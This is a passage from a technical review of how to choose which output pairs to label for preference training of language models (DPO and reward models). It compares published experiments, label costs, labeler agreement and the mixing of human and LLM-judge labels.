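The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each rule's pairs with DPO. They measured its average gain on four benchmarks, which test whether a model can solve school mathematics problems, follow explicit instructions, avoid common falsehoods, and give answers that an LLM judge rates as helpful. They also trained a reward model on each set of pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores good outputs above bad ones. All scores run from 0 to 1.

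| Rule | Average gap in the judge's rating | Mean benchmark gain | RewardBench 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| One large and one small model | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
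| Best and worst of all thirty | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |

The rules that created an average gap of more than 1.5 points between winner and loser all improved the policy by at least 0.111, and the others all improved it by less than 0.05. The quality of the winning outputs can't explain this difference. Winners averaged 4.86 out of 5 under double Thompson sampling, slightly above the 4.75 under DRTS. But the losers under double Thompson sampling averaged 4.58, so the policy learned very little from the contrast.

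A method that produced a good policy did not always produce a good reward model. InfoMax pairs gave a slightly better reward model than random pairs but one of the two worst policies. Pairing outputs from a large and a small model, always Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B, gave the best policy but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to the lack of variety in these pairs. A reward model could predict nearly every label by recognising the larger model's style, which would help little with outputs from other models.

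Choosing pairs also reduced the number of labels needed much more for policies than for reward models. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match a full dataset collected without active selection.

### Other seeds, prompts and training methods

The headline advantage for the reward model is doubtful, because it disappeared when Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds. The policy's mean gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the figure for random pairs, but the reward model's gains fell to 0.277 and 0.282, level with random choice. Tuning may explain the drop, since the researchers tried twelve settings for each active rule and kept those with the best benchmark results, while random choice had no such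 settings to tune.

The advantage for the policy held on three other prompt sets, where DRTS gained 0.088 to 0.107 and random pairs gained 0.033 to 0.052. The advantage depended much more on the training method than on the prompts. IPO and SimPO are two alternatives to DPO that also train directly on pairs.

| Training method | Random | Double Thompson sampling | One large and one small model | DRTS | DeltaUCB |
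|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.046 | +0.023 | +0.137 | +0.127 | +0.120 |
| IPO | +0.123 | +0.128 | +0.098 | +0.158 | +0.126 |
| SimPO | +0.166 | +0.103 | +0.145 | +0.181 | +0.175 |

With SimPO, random pairs gained more than any rule did with DPO, and DRTS beat random pairs by only 0.015, about the standard deviation between seeds. Most of SimPO's extra gain came from AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark that an LLM judge scores. On the other three benchmarks, random pairs with SimPO gained less on average (0.057) than DRTS pairs with DPO (0.083). Random choice also needed a large dataset to do well with IPO and SimPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB got close to their best results with far fewer labels. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by changing the training method, but only with plenty of cheap labels.

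The figure of 5,000 to 10,000 labels does not include those used to train the reward model that supplied the ensemble's features. Other developers had already trained that model, which has four billion parameters, to predict preferences. In a specialised field with no such model, the ensemble would have less information for choosing the first pairs.

The pairs of one large and one small model produced the best DPO policy. They needed no labels because the method assumes that the larger model's output is better. This method is therefore a useful baseline, along with random pairing, for evaluating selection rules for DPO on general-purpose prompts.

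### An active rule that lost to random choice

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested one active rule in online DPO, where the policy keeps writing new outputs during training and learns from labels on them. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small reward model, to GPT-5. For each trained policy, they measured how often a judge preferred its outputs to the starting model's, and how the policy's accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks.

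Oh and colleagues' rule first keeps the prompts for which the policy's output is most uncertain. It then picks the pairs of outputs for those prompts with the largest margin, which is the difference between the scores DPO's formula assigns to the two outputs. They call the rule uncertainty-based, but the second step selects the pairs for which the policy predicts the winner with the most confidence.

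Random choice had a higher average win rate than the active rule in 17 of 27 combinations of judge, model and task, with three runs for each rule. The 17 included all six combinations with judges from the GPT-5 family. GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model trained on random pairs to its starting model 54.7% of the time. With the active rule, it preferred the trained model only 49.0% of the time, so by this measure that training did not improve the model.

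The active rule did have one apparent benefit. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to give harmless answers, random pairs sometimes led to a collapse in its general abilities.

| Judge | Change in benchmark accuracy, random pairs | Change in benchmark accuracy, active rule |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | −9.6 points (standard deviation 15.9) | +0.1 (0.4) |
| DeBERTa | −12.4 points (14.1) | −0.4 (0.8) |

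Results varied widely between the runs behind these averages. With the Beaver judge, the figures for random pairs are consistent with two runs that lost almost nothing and one that lost about 28 points, so that comparison may depend on a single bad run. The active rule also had collapses. When Llama-3.2-3B learned general instruction following from DeBERTa's labels, it lost 9.4 points on average with the active rule and gained 1.1 with random pairs. The active rule may protect a fragile model in some settings, but three runs per combination are too few to show that.

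The collapses also show that a high win rate from a simulated judge doesn't prove that a policy has improved, because a weak judge can favor worse answers. In one Gemma-2B example with the Beaver judge, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero while the win rate rose from 50% to more than 70%.

Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. The extra time matters when a reward model supplies the labels within seconds, but it would hardly matter in a project that waits a week for each batch of human labels.

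Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models are already so capable, and their outputs so informative, that choosing pairs adds little over drawing them at random from the current policy. This may be right, but a selection rule that chose the wrong pairs would have given the same result.

### Two kinds of gap

DRTS also selects for wide gaps, and it did well, but it measures them with an ensemble trained to predict the judge's preferences. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested uses the policy's own implied scores, which reflect how much training has changed each output's probability. When training begins, the policy is identical to its starting model, so every gap is zero and the rule's first choices are arbitrary.

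Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, compared wide and narrow margins of this kind directly. They started with a version of LLaMA-3-8B that had already had one round of DPO on 10,000 pairs. The model wrote eight outputs for each of 20,000 prompts, giving 28 possible pairs each time. They then trained it further on the pair with the widest margin, the pair with the narrowest, or a random pair, using labels from the preference model PairRM. Win rates were highest after training on narrow margins, lower with random pairs, and lowest with wide margins. GPT-4, which had not supplied any labels, also evaluated the models.

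They found the same order when they ranked pairs across the whole set of prompts. Adding the 5,000 widest-margin pairs to the 15,000 narrowest produced a worse model, while adding the 5,000 narrowest to the 15,000 widest produced a much better one. Over three rounds of labelling and training, choosing narrow-margin pairs kept improving the model, whereas choosing pairs at random helped at first and then made it worse.

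Among pairs with the widest margin for their prompt, the output that the policy scored higher won only 63% of the judge's labels, compared with 55% among pairs with the narrowest margin. A wide margin is therefore weak evidence of a wide quality gap. It may instead reflect how far the policy has moved from its starting model, since Yang and colleagues found a rough tendency for pairs with wider margins to show a larger shift.

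The rule that Oh and colleagues tested failed, as one would expect from the earlier experiment. They acknowledge that they tested only one active rule, and their result provides little evidence about rules that choose pairs differently.

A narrow margin means that training has not yet taught the policy to favour one output over the other, but the two can still differ widely in quality. Suppose DPO has raised the probabilities of the practical list and the resignation list by the same factor, so their margin is zero, but any sensible judge would rate the practical list far higher. A label on this pair would be easy to get right and would teach the policy something new. None of these experiments tested a rule for choosing pairs with both a narrow margin and a wide quality gap.

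### A clearer signal or a sharper estimate

The case for close contests and the case for wide quality gaps rest on different uses of a label. In the first step of DPO, the policy still matches its starting model, so the loss treats every pair as an even contest. Each label then has the same weight and pushes the policy towards the output that won. If the better output wins with probability $p$, the average push towards it is proportional to

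$$\tfrac12\,p-\tfrac12\,(1-p)=p-\tfrac12$$

The information that a label gives about the scores is instead proportional to $p(1-p)$, for a fixed difference in the outputs' features. The two quantities move in opposite directions:

| Quality gap | Chance that the better output wins | Average push, $p-\frac12$ | Information, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.197 |
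| 3 | 95% | 0.45 | 0.045 |

A label on the pair with a gap of 3 pushes the policy about nine times as far in the right direction as a label on the pair with a gap of 0.2, but it provides less than a fifth as much information about how far apart the scores are. A predictable label can still be useful in DPO because the policy's behavior doesn't yet reflect that prediction, but it teaches almost nothing to a reward model that already predicts the result.

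The calculation assumes that the judge sometimes makes mistakes. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* always gave the same verdict on the same pair, so random error can't explain why close contests did so badly there. More likely, its consistent verdicts on near-ties barely reflect real quality. When two outputs score 4.86 and 4.58, a small quirk of the judge could decide the winner, and DPO would train the policy on that quirk. On a set of human comparisons, the judge agreed with people only 62.7% of the time.

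A wide gap also matters more than the absolute quality of the outputs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on pairs of outputs from weak models, with the winners coming from a 3-billion-parameter model. It scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 DPO model, which was trained on much better outputs from strong models. In another version, the winners came from a Llama model that is worse than Tülu 3 at school mathematics, yet training on them raised Tülu 3's accuracy in that subject by 5.5 points. Copying the winners would have made Tülu 3 worse, so it evidently learned from the direction of the difference between winners and losers.

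*ActiveUltraFeedback* applies the same idea in its pairs of one large and one small model. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 have also used it in training.

The conflict is smaller for reward models than the table suggests, because outputs that differ greatly in quality usually differ greatly in their features. In the earlier one-feature example, the better output in the most informative pair won 92% of the time. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by DRTS and DeltaUCB were about as good as those trained on random pairs, even though the chosen pairs had predictable winners. Zhao and Jun argue for near-ties in a narrower task, where the reward model must predict the winner of every pair correctly, even when the two outputs are almost equal.

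### Labelling one pair and training on another

DPO has to train the policy on the same pairs that are labeled, but a developer with a separate reward model can label one pair and train the policy on another. Asghari and colleagues do this in the Google DeepMind experiment with the tenfold saving. For each prompt, InfoMax picks two of the sixteen outputs, the simulated judge compares them, and the reward model trains on the resulting label. The policy then trains partly on that pair and partly on the outputs that the reward model scores highest and lowest of the sixteen.

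After each batch of 64 labels, the software also takes 64 new prompts and trains the policy on the best and worst outputs for them, and on the second-best and second-worst, without asking for any labels. The policy therefore trains on about 256 pairs per batch, of which only 64 have labels. For an output $y$ in a pair with $y'$, the policy's update is, leaving out the penalty for drift,

$$\Big(p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

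where $\pi(y)$ is the policy's probability of writing $y$ and $p(y\succ y')$ is the reward model's prediction. Apart from $\epsilon$, the factor in brackets is the average push from the table, so the widest predicted gaps get the strongest updates. The small positive constant $\epsilon$ is there because earlier versions improved for a while and then collapsed. The method seeks uncertain results when it spends labels and wide gaps when it trains the policy.

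The online version with random pairs updates its models in nearly the same way as the exploring version, but the exploring version has a slightly larger network for the final score. Asghari and colleagues report that this larger network did not help the other methods, so comparing the two online versions is a fairly good test of the effect of choosing pairs.

The random online version is harder to compare with ordinary RLHF because the two differ in more than one way. The online version updates both models after every batch, and it trains the policy on the best and worst outputs, while ordinary RLHF trains it on random pairs. Some of the gain attributed to online training may therefore come from the wide gap between the outputs in these pairs, which needed no labels. A fourth version collected fresh outputs every 25,600 labels and retrained from the start each time. It also did much better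 than ordinary RLHF, which suggests that new outputs from an improved policy account for part of the gain.

Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and exploration each bring enormous gains, but they don't separately report how many labels pair selection saves.

They also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. This did better than ordinary RLHF but was not competitive with their online method. Oh and colleagues also trained directly from labels, so selection in their experiment had no separate reward model to improve. This difference may help explain why selection appeared useful in one experiment but not the other.

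The thousandfold gain that Asghari and colleagues project for one million labels is an extrapolation from fitted curves for the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels:

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, the exponent $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the exploring method as for ordinary RLHF. The projection holds only if this ratio stays the same far beyond the tested range. It also assumes both win rates would eventually approach 100%. The same simulated judge supplied the labels and measured the win rates, so a policy could raise its win rate by learning that judge's quirks.

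### Where the outputs come from

A rule can only find wide gaps if the candidate pool contains them. Melikidze and colleagues tested DRTS with four different pools, again training with DPO:

| Models in the pool | Mean benchmark gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| The 5 largest and the 5 smallest | +0.090 |
| The 15 smallest, up to 23 billion parameters | +0.073 |
| The 15 largest, from 27 billion parameters | +0.017 |

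DRTS did worse with only the largest models than random choice did with all thirty models. Strong models nearly always got high ratings, so even their best and worst outputs were rated similarly. The smallest models wrote worse answers on average but were much more useful for training the policy. Much of the success of DRTS therefore comes from a pool that mixes strong and weak models.

Many RLHF projects sample all their outputs from one policy. These outputs tend to be similar, so DRTS may help as little with them as it did with the pool of large models, though Melikidze and colleagues did not test this. Asghari and colleagues got useful training pairs from the best and worst of sixteen outputs by one policy, but every version of their method used those pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pairs contributed.

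A mixed pool also takes a lot of compute. Generating thirty outputs for every prompt took about 600 hours of GPU time, while the selection loop took 32. Ten models gave most of the benefit, and a project that needs only 10,000 labelled pairs could generate outputs for fewer prompts.

The mixed pool also contained no outputs from the model that Melikidze and colleagues were training, so that model's characteristic mistakes might never come up for comparison. This may matter little for a single round of DPO, but it could matter more for a reward model that has to score the model's outputs throughout training. The researchers never trained a policy against their reward models, so their reward-model results come only from RewardBench 2.

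Early experiments in the same project show why that benchmark is not enough. While choosing a judge, the researchers tried a Skywork reward model that scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for the judge they eventually used. Policies trained on the Skywork model's labels were significantly worse.

### No live raters and no frontier models

In all of these experiments, the labels came from language models or reward models, some of which had learned from human preferences, rather than from people comparing outputs. Only Asghari and colleagues' simulated judge gave varying answers to the same question, and it drew them from a Bradley–Terry model. People's errors are less regular than that model's, and people also differ in what they want.

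Human error might make wide gaps more attractive, because labelers would agree on the winner more often. But the ensemble behind DRTS would have to learn which outputs are good from noisier labels. Disagreement about what makes a good answer is a greater concern. DRTS chooses each output based on how it compares with all the others, and Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF can serve a divided population arbitrarily badly when the two outputs in a pair depend on each other. This effect could not have appeared with a single judge, because there was no disagreement.

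No policy trained in these experiments had more than 9 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues say that larger models might leave even less room for selection to help, but might also respond to training in ways that are hard to predict. A developer of a frontier model would have no stronger model to write the winning outputs for a mixed pool. Delta learning suggests that winning outputs from a weaker model could be good enough, but the evidence comes from using a 3-billion-parameter model's outputs to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Whether a frontier model could still learn anything from the contrast between two much weaker models is an open question.

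## What do these methods ask of the people who compare?

The experiments on choosing pairs measured savings by the number of labels. That is a fair measure of work for a simulated judge, which answers immediately and requires the same work for a hard pair as for an easy one. People have to read both outputs, make more mistakes when the two are close, and aren't always available when the software selects the next pair. Halving the number of labels may therefore save much less than half of the work.

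### Minutes and dollars

The time a comparison takes depends mainly on how much there is to read or hear. Listeners in *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) played each of two music clips for 22.8 seconds on average. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared stories of about 500 words on six qualities. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed people who compared two long answers to a deliberately difficult question about a document. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, employed 29 professionals who each compared about 40 sets of three answers in an eight-hour day and could use any tool to check facts. The last column assumes $18 an hour, the estimated rate that *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) gives for English-speaking crowd workers.

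| Comparison | Time | Cost at $18 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two music clips | 46 seconds of listening on average | $0.23 |
| Two 500-word stories | 1.8 to 7 minutes, depending on the rater | $0.54–2.09 |
| Two long answers about a document | 7 minutes on average | $2.10 |
| Three Chinese answers, with fact-checking | 12 minutes on average | $3.60 |

The range for stories comes from the raters' medians. The fastest rater worked at a steady pace, and the paper treats that rater's labels as valid, so one person can take almost four times as long as another to produce the same number of valid labels.

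Experts cost far more. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores of legal work from practising lawyers. Their time, valued at $125 or $1,000 an hour depending on who had recruited them, came to about $48,500, or $16 per judgment. Comparisons took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

At seven minutes per label, the 20,000 labels in Asghari and colleagues' experiment would take people about 2,300 hours and cost $42,000, while the 200,000 labels for ordinary RLHF would cost $420,000. If the tenfold saving held with people, it would pay for a great deal of computing. Oh and colleagues' active rule added just under three minutes to each cycle, which is less time than one person needs for a single comparison of this kind.

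Choosing pairs carefully saves much less money when an LLM does the judging. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that each label on a TikTok comment cost 8.3 cents from a human and about a tenth of a cent from GPT-5.2, though judging two long outputs would cost more in both cases. Melikidze and colleagues saved about 50,000 labels by choosing pairs. Those labels would cost about $105,000 at $2.10 each but only $50 at a tenth of a cent, and generating the mixed pool of outputs took about 600 hours of GPU time. With labels that cheap, it still makes sense to choose pairs carefully to get a better model, but not just to save labels.

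### What a hard pair costs

If two outputs are equally likely to be better before anyone compares them, a label that is right with probability $p$ provides $1-H(p)$ bits of information about which one is better, where $H$ is the binary entropy. Prior knowledge about the pair can only lower this figure.

| Chance that a label is right | Bits about which output is better | People needed for a majority that is right about 90% of the time | $p(1-p)$ |
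|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.71 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 39 | 0.24 |

A rule that seeks close contests may therefore need six times as many labels to settle each pair, or nearly eight times as many by the majority test. The lower rows are realistic even for experts. Yang and colleagues had a language model write legal work at three intended levels of quality, and lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time. Some of the mismatches may have occurred because the prompts didn't always produce the intended difference in quality.

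However, a reward model doesn't need every pair settled. Suppose that in each of 400 pairs of career advice, one answer is one unit more practical than the other, and people prefer the more practical answer 60% of the time. One label per pair can't settle which answer most people prefer in that pair. But all 400 labels together estimate the model's weight on practicality, whose true value is 0.41, with a standard error of 0.10. The model can then predict with confidence which answer most people prefer in each pair. Close comparisons suit this purpose because, for the same difference in features, a label that is right 60% of the time gives about 28% more Fisher information than one that is right 75% of the time (last column of the table).

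This argument works only if people can perceive the difference. In a robotics experiment in *DAPPER* (2025), people called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they stated a preference, more than 80% of their answers were correct. If they had been forced to guess on the indistinguishable pairs, about 62% of all their answers would have been right, giving 0.04 bits of information per question. Letting them answer "can't tell" raises this to 0.11 bits, because it separates judgments from guesses. Developers who discard ties or force a choice lose that difference.

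*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* similarly found that pairs chosen because an ensemble disagreed about them often looked identical to people. Choosing pairs by mutual information does not solve this problem by itself. If half of the plausible models confidently favour one output and half the other because of a feature that people can't see, the pair scores highly because each model predicts a clear answer, but people can only guess.

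### Second opinions

People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If errors are independent and all pairs are equally hard, a single label matches the person's usual preference about 80% of the time, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. Judgments of "slightly better" changed more often than judgments of "much better", so the researchers tested their models only on pairs judged "much better".

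Different labelers typically agree with each other 60–75% of the time in preference data, so much of their disagreement could come from each person's own inconsistency. But the sample was small, and the task was an unusual one in which people judged how an assistant should use what it remembers about a user.

Published agreement figures vary widely, partly because projects treat disagreement differently, and they can't be compared without knowing how many judgments the developers discarded. Many use a version of Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found diverging preferences in about 39% of 10,000 pairs with four labels each, and reports a κ of 0.27. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), κ for ratings of helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the developers collected up to five ratings per output and kept the three that agreed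 best. Part of that rise comes from the selection itself, which would increase agreement even if the ratings were random. If five people each flip a coin, at least three of the results match, so keeping the best three would give perfect agreement. The effect is weaker, but still present, on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports 0.89 for preferences on 40,476 samples.

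Some selection rules require many people to label the same pair. With 16 features, an optimal design may put all of its labels on as few as 136 pairs. With a budget of 33,000 labels, each pair then needs about 240, and each of those should come from a different person. A developer can avoid this repetition by choosing many different pairs with similar feature differences.

Dueling bandits that estimate every win rate separately have the same difficulty. A standard margin of error after $n$ comparisons of a pair and $t$ comparisons overall is

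$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\log t}{n}}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and one comparison for each of the 120 pairs among sixteen outputs, the margin is ±1.5, which is too wide to rule out any probability between 0 and 1. In *Preference is More than Comparisons*, Wang, Sun and Li blame this inefficiency for the limited use of dueling bandits in practice. Their method also counts each result as partial evidence about other pairs with outputs similar to the ones compared. The margin then shrinks faster, but the estimate becomes biased if the user doesn't find the outputs as similar as the software does.

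### Eleven days or one

A Swiss tournament among 100 outputs has 50 matches per round, and the software can't pair outputs with similar scores until the previous round is complete. Eleven rounds make 550 comparisons and take 11 days if each round takes a day. A list of 550 pairs fixed in advance can go out all at once. At seven minutes per comparison, eleven people could finish it in a day, working just under six hours each. In the tournament, the same eleven people would each have about half an hour of work per day.

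Waiting between rounds would delay adaptive methods with small batches far more. Asghari and colleagues updated their models after every 64 labels, so collecting 20,000 labels would take 313 rounds. That is ten months at one round per day, or six years at one round per week, the usual pace for commercial vendors. With 64 people available at once, a round could in principle take seven minutes and the whole project under 40 hours, but each round would have to wait for the slowest person.

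Batches are the usual compromise. Six weekly deliveries would split 20,000 labels into batches of about 3,300, and the software would choose each batch using the answers from all earlier batches. Within a batch, it would have to avoid repetition by choosing varied comparisons. Nobody has measured with human labelers how much of the benefit remains with batches.

The delay depends on how many rounds must run in sequence, not on the total number of labels. A developer with sixteen outputs for each of 1,000 prompts could run 1,000 four-round Swiss tournaments side by side. Each round would have 8,000 matches across all the prompts, and the tournaments would finish in four weekly batches. To keep people busy between rounds, the software could choose the third batch while they label the second, using only the answers to the first.

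### Getting more from each reading

When people rank several outputs at once, as Ouyang and colleagues' labelers did in 2022, they give more information for each output they read. A perfect ranking of nine outputs provides 18.5 bits, or about 2 bits per output, while a perfect comparison of two provides half a bit per output. But sorting nine outputs takes at least 19 mental comparisons, so ranking saves work only where reading takes longer than deciding. Researchers also lose control over which pairs people compare.

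CH-Wang and colleagues asked people to do more than choose the better answer in each pair. People also marked the passages they liked and disliked and ticked reasons. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the comparison alone. The language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers paired each revision with the previous version for training. In human judgments, the model trained on these pairs had an Elo rating of 1,634, against 1,465 for one trained on ordinary comparisons. The 95% interval for the gap ran from 4 to 247 points, and the ordinary model had only 277 training pairs. Still, the method offers an alternative to searching a candidate pool for an informative pair, since it uses the feedback to create one.

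Robotics researchers have long tried to make questions easier. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) looked for questions that were informative but that people could also answer, noting that difficult questions frustrate users. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) observes that someone teaching a robot attends to some aspects of a task and neglects others. Its method identifies the aspects the teaching covered poorly, asks for comparisons that bear on those, and tells the person what to look at. In simulations with few questions, targeting them this way did up to 30.8% better than standard active learning. In a study with real users, targeting the questions and telling people what to look at each improved the learned reward significantly, and each made the other more effective. For language models, a note such as "these answers differ mainly in whether the advice is safe" might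 help in the same way, but it would also influence what the labeler values.

Response time is a further source of information, and recording it takes no effort from the labeler. Psychologists often describe choice with the drift-diffusion model. Evidence for one option accumulates at a rate $v$, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a limit of $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, and the person then answers. If $v$ is the difference in score, the chance of choosing the first option is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. The average time to decide is

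$$\frac{\tanh(v/2)}{2v}$$

People should therefore take about 1.6 times as long to choose between two evenly matched outputs as between two where the better one wins 95% of the time. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses this link between decision time and preference strength to learn how strong a preference is. The average end point equals $v$ times the average time, so dividing the average end point by the average time gives the score difference.

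Response times matter most when people disagree. In the example based on Gölz and colleagues' proof, the labels split evenly and hid a 5% minority with a strong preference for one special output. Under the drift-diffusion model, that minority takes about 40% as long as the majority to decide, so votes for the special output are about 6% faster on average. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) develops this idea for labelers whose preferences differ. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't always learn a new person's preferences from examples in its prompt if those examples include only choices, and shows that adding response times removes this obstacle.

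In practice, the signal would be weak. Detecting a 6% difference would take roughly 3,000 timed labels on one pair, even if the times covered only the decision. Real times also include reading, and the story raters' median times differed by a factor of four for reasons that probably had little to do with strength of preference. Any practical method would have to compare times from the same person on texts of similar length.

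### Training, wording and motives

People's answers also depend on their training and on exactly what they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid towards a goal. People compared two short stretches of a route. They could judge each stretch by the points the vehicle earned during it, or by how close the vehicle's moves were to the best possible ones. These criteria can conflict, as when the vehicle collects a coin but drives away from the goal.

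In one experiment, the researchers taught ten people to use the first criterion and ten others to use the second. Both groups' answers moved significantly towards the criterion they had learned. Another experiment, with nine people per group, changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards points earned. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleports, one question was meant to make people consider the expected total, but it moved their answers significantly towards the quality of the decisions.

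Training may also tire labellers. When people learned to judge the quality of moves in one game and then labelled a different game, the training did not significantly affect how closely their answers followed that criterion. They reported more trouble concentrating than people who had learned to count points, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. The researchers also note that the distinction between these criteria mostly vanishes when a language model gives a single answer. The wording of instructions still matters, because if a developer changes it between batches, the reward model may fit the resulting shift in answers as if people's preferences had changed.

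Some labelers answer carelessly or try to steer the result, and mechanism design, the study of rules that give people a reason to be honest, offers partial remedies. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats carelessness as a contract problem, because the company can't observe effort and usually has no true label to check against, so pay has to reward effort indirectly. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study strategic answers in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They prove that a single labeler can make the policy from an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. They also prove that with $k$ labelers, any method that always makes honesty the best strategy achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility. Their compromise fits a reward model to each labeler separately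 and takes the median of each weight, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. If five people's weights for warmth are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the last person pretends that hers is 6, the mean jumps from 0.4 to 1.48 but the median stays at 0.4. The method limits the gain from lying but doesn't remove it, and it needs enough varied labels from every person. The proof also assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance. If they were chosen adaptively, a dishonest answer could also influence the next questions.

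### Which pairs should go to people?

Since human labels cost so much more, a developer may want an LLM judge to label most pairs and people to label the rest. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) propose a way to divide the pairs for problems with a definite answer. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem. The software takes a solution with the most common final answer as the winner and one with the rarest as the loser. If the most common answer is common enough, the policy trains on this pair without any outside label.

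An outside judge checks two kinds of pair. The first comes from problems on which the eight solutions agree least. The second comes from unfamiliar problems on which the solutions agree well. A problem counts as unfamiliar if its representation inside the network is far from those of problems the judge has already confirmed. This second kind is meant to catch errors that the model makes consistently, and in the last round the judge found that more than 82% of these pairs had the wrong winner. The model also writes new problems similar to those it has solved correctly, and labels them itself.

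Over four rounds of 300 outside labels, Llama-3-8B's accuracy changed as follows:

| Training | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 4.6% | 7.7% |
| Random pairs, outside labels only | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| CoAct's pairs, outside labels only | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Full CoAct | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

The second and third rows give the fairest test of choosing pairs. Choice alone added 1.8 points in school mathematics, 3.9 in physics and nothing in competition mathematics, so most of CoAct's advantage in mathematics came from the labels and problems that the model supplied itself. The outside judge was GPT-5, not a person, and it had the correct answers. Xu and colleagues say that GPT-5 did about as well without them and conclude that strong models can replace people here. Counting final answers would not work for career advice,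 because sixteen lists of advice have no final answer to count.

People can also guide the LLM judge instead of comparing pairs themselves. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), LLM judges given human guidance and retrieved examples matched human-verified labels 93% of the time on one measure and 84% on another, compared with 81% and 76% for people working without LLM tools.

Xu and colleagues support the mixture with a theorem. With $N_o$ correct outside labels and $N_{ai}$ labels from the AI, of which a share $\epsilon$ is wrong, the policy's shortfall improves by a factor of at least

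$$\sqrt{1+\frac{N_{ai}(1-2\epsilon)^2}{N_o}}$$

For 1,200 outside labels and 12,000 AI labels with a 20% error rate, the factor is 2.1. But the theorem assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. Right answers then outnumber wrong ones on every pair, and more labels make the right answers easier to identify.

Now suppose the AI judge is always wrong on one fifth of the pairs, perhaps those in which the worse answer is longer, and always right on the others. The overall error rate is still 20%. But the affected pairs have 2,400 wrong AI labels and, if people label randomly chosen pairs, only 240 correct human ones. A model fitted to the combined labels learns to prefer the longer answer on those pairs. Even if all 1,200 human labels went to the affected pairs, the wrong AI labels would outnumber them two to one, so developers have to remove or down-weight the AI labels on those pairs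 as well.

Such errors do occur. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, three people marked about 20% of users' characteristics as relevant to a given prompt, while LLM judges marked 40–60%. Adding a second LLM judge may not reveal the problem, because judges that share a bias will agree with each other. *TaP* (2025) found that LLM judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with almost 80% for people. A developer can detect a shared bias by having people label a random sample of the pairs that the judge rates as settled, including those it rates most confidently.
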